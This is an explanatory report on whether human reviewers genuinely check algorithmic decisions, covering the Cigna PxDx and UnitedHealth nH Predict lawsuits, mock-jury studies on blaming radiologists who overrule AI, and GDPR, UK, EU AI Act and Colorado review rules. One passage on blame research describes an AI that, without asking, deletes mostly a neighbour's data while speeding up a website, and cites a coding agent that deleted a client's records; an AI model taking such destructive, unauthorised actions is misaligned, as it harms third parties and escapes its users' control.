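Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it necessary and Cigna paid. Someone who considered van Terheyden's symptoms could have disagreed with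 the list, though the second Cigna doctor did not.

### Three hundred thousand denials

ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing each for one minute would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

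Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays but do not prevent care.

The company gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions. The company says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It disputes the 1.2-second figure and argues that doctors could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence.

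That last argument has some force, because a doctor may have little to add to each claim if experts have settled that a test is useless for a given condition. But the argument holds only if the diagnosis code captures everything relevant about the patient, and Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention medical records. Cigna's filing also cites ProPublica as saying that PxDx was just a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. In the article, that statement is in a paragraph presenting the views of Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system.

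The figures are evidence of how much reviewing the doctors did. ProPublica did not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so the rate at which doctors missed errors is unknown.

The reviews may have been so short because proper ones would have cost Cigna more than they saved. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it later did. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, Cigna would have done better to keep paying for the test without review.

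### What the court let proceed

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

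The judge did weigh evidence on one point, whether PxDx had been used to deny each plaintiff's coverage. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with its own letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received no such letter. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this, so those three lost the claims that depended on PxDx. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the plaintiff the case is named after.

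| Claim | Ruling, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna owed the patients benefits | Dismissed for all six, who had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment |
| Cigna breached its duty as a fiduciary, which must follow the plan and act in members' interests | Allowed for three |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law by letting software make decisions that the state reserves for clinicians | Allowed for two |

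The second claim arises under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. It argued that it had kept the promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx. The judge rejected this argument even under the standard most favourable to Cigna, because the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

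The third claim relies on a California statute under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge read the statute the same way as the policies, reasoning that if doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per case, the software made the decision and the doctors could not even have overseen it. Both the policies and the statute specify only who must decide, but the judge took "decide" to require more than signing a denial.

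On this reading, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that any particular denial was medically wrong, because the alleged breach is the missing review. The drawback for patients is that the clearest remedy is an order to change how Cigna handles claims. The plaintiffs have also asked for money that Cigna gained from the practice, but the claim for unpaid benefits is no longer part of the case.

The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. By August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by October 29 and that briefing continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

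### nH Predict: staff and the algorithm's estimate

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* also say that software replaced doctors' decisions, but they describe a different kind of pressure. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two deceased patients brought the suit in 2023. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

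The tool, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. According to Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, it compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). Potter recounts that Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

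Potter also cites naviHealth documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. The target probably applied to averages across many patients, but even then an employee could rarely side with a treating doctor who wanted another week.

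The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of nH Predict denials were overturned on appeal, which many people have repeated as a "90% error rate". They also say that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would not be reviewed again. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most. Appeals also often succeed without this tool. Potter reports that more than 80% of appeals across Medicare Advantage succeeded in 2023.

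UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) leaves that question for later. It mentions a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A higher denial rate doesn't necessarily mean more incorrect denials, and naviHealth may have changed other things besides the software.

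On February 13, 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the judge ruled on which claims could proceed. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because, as in the Cigna case, the company had promised human review. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told patients that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

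UnitedHealth wanted the case to begin with only the question of whether it used nH Predict "in place of" its physicians for the named patients, but the court refused. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and on how the company evaluated and paid the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. UnitedHealth must also hand over its internal AI review board's records on nH Predict, but not the tool's source code or data. This wider inquiry matters because a doctor can make every decision personally and still have little freedom to disagree with the software.

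In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August, UnitedHealth was trying to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars courts from questioning prices that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company asked more than a year after the deadline.

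### Do the new state laws test the review?

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, added to the section of state law that the Cigna plaintiffs rely on. Under the Act, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other competent licensed professional must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history. The Act covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a matching list is not an algorithm. It also forbids tools that rely solely on data about groups of patients.

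The Act therefore requires more than a signature, because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would struggle to show compliance. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case, limit daily volume, or regulate the targets employers give reviewers. It requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but it doesn't require an equivalent test of the doctors. A doctor who glanced at each file for 15 seconds and accepted the software's answer would be much harder to catch.

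Other states passed related laws in 2025. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona's law addresses the doctor's review more directly. It requires a medical director to examine each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Proving that a doctor lacked independent judgement would still require evidence such as time records or the share of recommendations the doctor rejected. An insurer could test its doctors' judgement directly by mixing claims it has verified as payable with those marked for denial, and counting how many of the payable claims the doctors approve.

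These laws also have limited reach. Federal law largely shields employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. It also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so a state law like California's would probably not have protected Lokken.

### The signer and the designer

If the allegations are true, the main problem at Cigna was volume rather than automation complacency. The doctors had no realistic chance to review 121,000 claims in two months, however alert they were, so training them to distrust the software would have achieved little. The default made matters worse, because one click denied a whole batch, while keeping a claim from being denied presumably meant stopping to open a file. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, having to type in a correction made people less willing to object. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of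 how many PxDx cases they had handled. At naviHealth, the alleged target went further by penalizing disagreement.

The employer controls all of these conditions. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. Another former official who helped conceive PxDx said colleagues had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

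The signing doctors still bear some responsibility. They knew that their signatures presented the denials as medical decisions, and they could have refused to sign without reading. But the patients sued the companies, not the doctors. The companies had promised that a doctor would make the decision, so the plaintiffs can win without showing that any individual doctor was careless. Some of the public blame, however, fell on individual doctors. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried the name of the doctor who signed it, and ProPublica named three medical directors alongside the number of claims each had denied in two months.

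## Mock juries: how a disagreeing AI changes blame

The patients in the insurance cases sued companies, but a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis can also sue the doctor. In the United States, a jury may then decide whether the doctor was negligent. If the hospital used an AI checker, jurors may learn whether it caught what the doctor missed. Courts have decided too few such cases to show a pattern, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in short written cases.

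### One missed diagnosis, five versions

Michael Bernstein's group at Brown University, which also ran the chest X-ray experiment on recorded AI verdicts, published one of these studies in NEJM AI in 2025. Of the 1,334 US adults in the study, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about one who missed a cancer, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

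Participants given the same case read about the same mistake and harm, but the researchers randomly varied the information about an AI. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table, based on AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, shows the share who answered "no", siding with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
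|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist's case more than agreeing with it helped. When the AI had caught the bleed, support for the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). For the cancer, support was 13.5 points higher. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, support for the patient was only 6.3 points lower for the bleed and 1.7 points lower for the cancer, and both differences could be due to chance.

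The extra blame may be fair. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible, and a doctor who has been warned has less excuse for missing it. But participants had little other evidence, since they couldn't look at the scan or hear from an expert how hard the bleed was to see.

### What an error rate means

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. When the AI had caught the bleed, learning that half of its alarms were false cut support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had missed it, learning that 1% of its all-clears were wrong cut support from 50% to 34%. Support also fell in the cancer case, but with about 136 people in each group, those drops could easily be chance.

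In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" but sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That would explain the effect of the 50% figure. But the 1% figure makes the AI sound excellent, so participants may instead have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see.

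Neither figure is the AI's miss rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Half of its alarms are false and about 1% of its 980 all-clears are wrong, as in the study, yet it misses half of all bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, an AI with the same two rates would miss about 8% of them. A lawyer who quoted the 1% figure could easily give jurors the wrong idea of how good the AI was.

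The 50% figure is also a weaker excuse than participants seem to have thought. If 2% of scans show a bleed and half of the AI's alarms are correct, an alarm raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50%. That is a strong reason to look again before giving the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse.

### Reading the scan before the AI's flag

The same group then tested whether blame depended on how the radiologist worked with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in March 2026, gave 282 people a version of the brain-bleed case. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

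In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the people given the first version, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those given the second. The difference is about 22 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

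The workflow changed the blame even though the flag, the wrong conclusion and the injury were the same in both versions. The share who blamed the radiologist after two readings was close to the 56.3% in the earlier study's version with no AI. The extra blame for contradicting a correct AI had nearly disappeared, although the comparison is rough because it spans two separate studies.

The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so Carey can't be right to suggest, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that participants were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI's finding. Participants may have respected a judgement formed independently, or just given credit for extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have helped to separate these explanations. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist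 Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the bleed too.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein presents the choice as a trade-off, since reading twice takes longer but seems to reduce liability. The benefit to patients is less clear, because in the experiments with heart sounds and mammograms, deciding before seeing the AI's answer gave little protection against wrong advice. A hospital that adopts double reading might therefore reduce its legal risk more than its error rate. The first reading could also become a formality, since participants knew only that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, and a five-second glance would fit that description.

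Carey describes a different arrangement at Virtual Radiologic, a US radiology company, which uses AI results only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI disagrees with the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This takes extra time only when the two disagree. But a radiologist who refuses to change a wrong report will presumably have overruled a colleague as well as the AI, and these mock-jury studies did not test how people would judge that.

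### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

An earlier experiment seems to show that agreeing with an AI protects doctors from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer, whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

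In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
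|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. People therefore cared about both, but more about whether the AI agreed. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but including them did not change the pattern.

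Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults in 2023, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the effect may have shrunk because the later survey worded its question differently.

Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so the ratings can't show whether agreeing with the AI lowers blame or disagreeing raises it. The brain-bleed and cancer cases did include such a doctor, and the main effect there was extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI. The most cautious reading is that doctors who use an AI face less blame if they agree with it than if they disagree, but perhaps no less than doctors without one.

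In all these cases, participants also knew that the patient had come to harm. If the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, participants could easily conclude in hindsight that the advice was right. Juries never see the cases in which a doctor was wise to overrule the AI, because nobody sues when the patient recovers.

### Where an AI's share of the blame goes

When an AI itself causes the harm, some people want to blame the software, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame by asking 199 US adults to judge two of four cases each. One case resembles that of the coding agent that deleted a client's records. A restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up a website but doesn't mention that a neighbour's business shares the server. The AI finds the disk full and, without asking, deletes old data, most of it the neighbour's. The neighbour, who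 managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups, loses $100,000.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three. The table shows three participants who started with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript.

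| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third moved blame to the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share. Where a victim's own fault reduces compensation, the third participant's new answer would lower the victim's maximum recovery on a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

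In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That includes people who, like the second participant, only scaled up the shares. In 27% of judgements, the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share. But in 26 of the 97, the deployer absorbed all or most of the AI's share, which will usually have been more than its proportional share. The results show that the AI's blame often goes partly to people other than the deployer, but not that people generally favour deployers.

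The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgements. Users are the closest equivalent here to a human reviewer, so this gives some support to the idea of a moral crumple zone. The support is indirect because the users had given an AI a task or shared its output, and none had the job of checking it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to control who pays. Under some legal rules, a small change in fault can greatly change the payment. For example, a victim who is 49% at fault may recover about half the loss, while one who is 50% at fault gets nothing. After learning one of these rules, participants divided the fault again, using a calculator that showed the payments.

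People moved a share of blame across the line that mattered in only 10 of 258 judgements (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who learned only rules without such a line. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. Nguyen and colleagues pooled them and estimated that these rules raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

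Nine of the ten changes helped the victim, though no participant mentioned the money when explaining a change. Some changes were suspiciously exact. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make the deployer liable for the user's share as well, explaining that they assumed the deployer had promised to keep the data safe.

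The experiment probably understates how often this would happen in a case with an obviously rich defendant. Participants saw reminders of their earlier answers, which may have encouraged consistency, and nobody told them which defendant could afford to pay. Many had also started too far from the line for a small change to move them across it.

### Keeping or deleting the flag

A doctor who has heard of these results has a reason to agree with any AI alarm that will stay on record. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests, and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone else.

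A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a radiologist orders another scan whenever the chance of a bleed seems higher than 4%, and fears a missed bleed in proportion to the chance of losing a lawsuit over it. If a recorded flag raises the chance of losing from 56.3% to 72.9%, the radiologist would start ordering scans at about 3.1%. The flag may also make the patient more likely to sue, which would lower the threshold further. These extra scans would be in addition to any that the flag justifies medically.

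Radiologists seemed to respond this way in the chest X-ray experiment, where Bernstein and colleagues found slightly more unneeded scans when a false alarm would stay on file. The incentive can also help, because it pushes doctors to take correct alarms seriously. And any single scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. Carey reports one company's estimate that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about every seven years.

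Deleting the flags would remove this pressure, but it would also destroy evidence. A patient could not prove that the radiologist had received a warning, and a hospital could not check which warnings its doctors had wrongly dismissed or how many of its AI's alarms were false. The false-alarm figure was what helped the radiologist most in the brain-bleed case.

Radiologists also argued about whether to save the marks made by older detection software. In AuntMinnie's *cad marks to save or not to save*, one adviser argues that a mistake is easier to defend than missing data, and that saving some marks but not others will look bad in court. AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* includes advice to record the software version with its marks, because a later version might find things that the one in use could not. Without that record, jurors might judge a doctor against a warning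 that nobody could have received at the time.

A doctor who overrules a recorded flag can also write down why. Kusterbeck reports advice that this makes it harder for the patient's lawyer to argue that the computer identified the fatal problem and the doctor ignored it. These experiments did not test written reasons, but the double-reading result suggests they might help, since people were more lenient when they had some sign that the radiologist had thought independently. However, the patient's lawyer could attack a written reason that turns out to be wrong.

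### From a vignette to a verdict

All these studies measure what individuals think after reading a short description. A real jury hears witnesses, receives detailed instructions from a judge and discusses the case. It also has to decide whether the mistake caused the injury, which the oncology experiments assumed.

Expert evidence is probably the most important difference between the Nature Health study and a real trial. Participants in the study read that radiologists must use the care and skill "ordinarily used by radiologists", but they had to guess what that was. In a trial, each side's expert would explain normal practice and could show jurors the scan. If the experts agreed that the bleed was obvious, the AI's flag might add little. If they disagreed, the flag could decide the case, because jurors might see it as the only assessment of the scan that neither side had paid for.

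German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases, and the German physicians' ratings give some indication of what such experts might think. The physicians rated the doctor's decisions more favourably than US adults did, but they still preferred decisions that followed the AI, particularly when the dose was unusual. Leaving the question to experts might therefore lead to fewer findings of negligence but still disadvantage doctors who overrule an AI. However, these physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have had little experience of giving evidence in court.

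The effect could also be larger for juries than for individuals, because juries decide as a group. If 56.3% of people side with the patient, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has about a 56% chance of starting with a majority for the patient. If 72.9% do, the chance is about 92%. Discussion and evidence could then change many minds, and a bare majority is often not enough for a verdict.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers and insurers settle cases partly based on what they expect a jury would decide. Hospitals and insurers also write policies to reduce their legal risk, so even an inaccurate belief that juries punish doctors for overruling an AI could change how doctors work.

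## When the law accepts that a person really reviewed

The judge in the Cigna case had to infer from an insurer's promise and a state statute that a doctor who "decides" must do more than push a button. Several newer data protection and AI laws explicitly set conditions that a person's involvement must meet to count.

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a job, and hiring software scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the application of someone who scored 34, looks at it for 15 seconds and clicks "reject". Four laws each apply a different test to decide whether the recruiter really reviewed that application.

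| Law | Test | If the click doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Was the rejection based solely on automated processing? | The rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Was a person meaningfully involved? | The rejection is usually lawful, but the applicant can contest it and have a person intervene |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Did a competent, trained person with authority oversee the software? | The employer has broken the Act, even if the rejection was right |
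| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Did the score materially influence the rejection? | The employer must explain the rejection and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review |

### A score that is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban in principle, so it protects applicants who never invoke it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the exceptions, which are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law allows.

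European data protection authorities have long advised that a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from the ban on "solely" automated decisions. Otherwise, an employer could easily avoid the ban by having someone click a button. The authorities' guidance says the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank received a poor score for a woman the court calls OQ and refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The most important fact, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on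 Article 22 GDPR*, was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a finding about how lenders behave. The same software could be making decisions for one lender and merely informing another. The court also worried about a gap in people's rights. Anyone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ would have had to ask the bank, which would not normally know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

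According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the judgment puts the duties on the agency as well as the lender. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets it as covering cases in which bank staff took part but nearly always followed the score.

On that reading, if recruiters reject 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 40, the score is probably the decision, even if a person enters each rejection. If they reject only 60, it probably isn't, but the court did not set a threshold. Where the score is the decision, a vendor that produces scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA did, might have to comply with Article 22. Many hiring vendors instead process applications on the employer's instructions, which would leave the employer responsible.

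The employer's best evidence would be a record of low-scoring applicants whom recruiters interviewed anyway, with the recruiters' reasons. The employer would also need to show what qualifications the recruiters had. Uber closed some drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud, and said that its employees had investigated each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

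### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. A hiring score is profiling, so an employer's heavy reliance on one makes the decision more likely to count as solely automated.

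The UK also dropped the general ban. An employer may let software reject applicants on its own if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it, and have a person intervene. Stricter rules apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

An employer therefore has less to lose by admitting that its recruiter adds nothing, which may discourage sham reviews. But people then examine only the rejections that applicants contest. In the insurance lawsuits, no estimate of the share of patients who appealed was above 5%.

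A review that passes the test also removes these safeguards, because they cover only decisions that are solely automated. Suppose the recruiter spends ten minutes on the application but reads it with the score of 34 in mind and finds only its weaknesses. That is probably meaningful involvement, so the applicant loses the right under these articles to have someone else review the decision. The applicant might have been better off if the software alone had rejected them.

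In AI guidance written before the change, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The government can also specify by regulation kinds of human involvement that do or don't count as meaningful. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

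### Competent overseers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight, whether or not a particular decision was automated. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such software so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits and to interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

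Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the software and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

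The recruiter's employer would need training records, written authority for recruiters to advance any applicant, and evidence that they have time to use that authority. But the Act does not set a minimum review time or rate of disagreement. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

A requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is also weak. In Skitka's flight experiment, warnings helped people resist some of the automated aid's wrong instructions but did not help them notice what it had missed. A recruiter who knows about automation bias may reject an obviously wrong score but overlook a strong applicant whom the software ranked 150th.

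The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification matters because, in the experiments on pairs described earlier, a second person helped much less when both relied on the same machine.

### Colorado's presumption

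Colorado's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including hiring. The state adopted detailed rules in November 2026, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If software scores or ranks a person and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the software materially influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise.

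In a similar example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the review will probably rebut it. A manager who looks only at a ranked list and hires the top name cannot rebut the presumption.

To show that a person really reviewed a decision, it helps to have evidence that they independently considered substantial information other than the score and had enough time to do so. They also need the authority to conduct that review and the expertise to understand the information. Evidence that they decided against the software's recommendation also helps. The recruiter who spent 15 seconds on the application took too little time and probably considered too little information.

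The state considered two versions of this test. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) shows that one would have let an employer rely on a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the score. The other required someone with authority and understanding to review substantial independent information. By October the state had chosen the second version, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

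The medical experiments partly support that choice. Doctors who recorded their own answer first often abandoned it after seeing the AI's, so a recorded first judgement does not prove that the final one was independent. But reading more information does not prove independence either if the recruiter already knows the score.

Crenshaw objected that the October draft applied the presumption only when the decision was consistent with the software's output. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would fall under the presumption, so in Crenshaw's view the rule "penalizes accuracy". In the passages Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption, and disagreeing with the software is a way to rebut it. That seems to answer part of the objection, but an employer with accurate software will still have fewer disagreements to cite.

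The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the rejection was wrong or discriminatory. If the law applies, the employer must explain the software's role to the rejected applicant within 30 days. An applicant who asks for a human review should receive confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI "may not assist" in that review. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules also specify when a company may decline such a request.

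Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Staney adds that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by xAI, an AI company.

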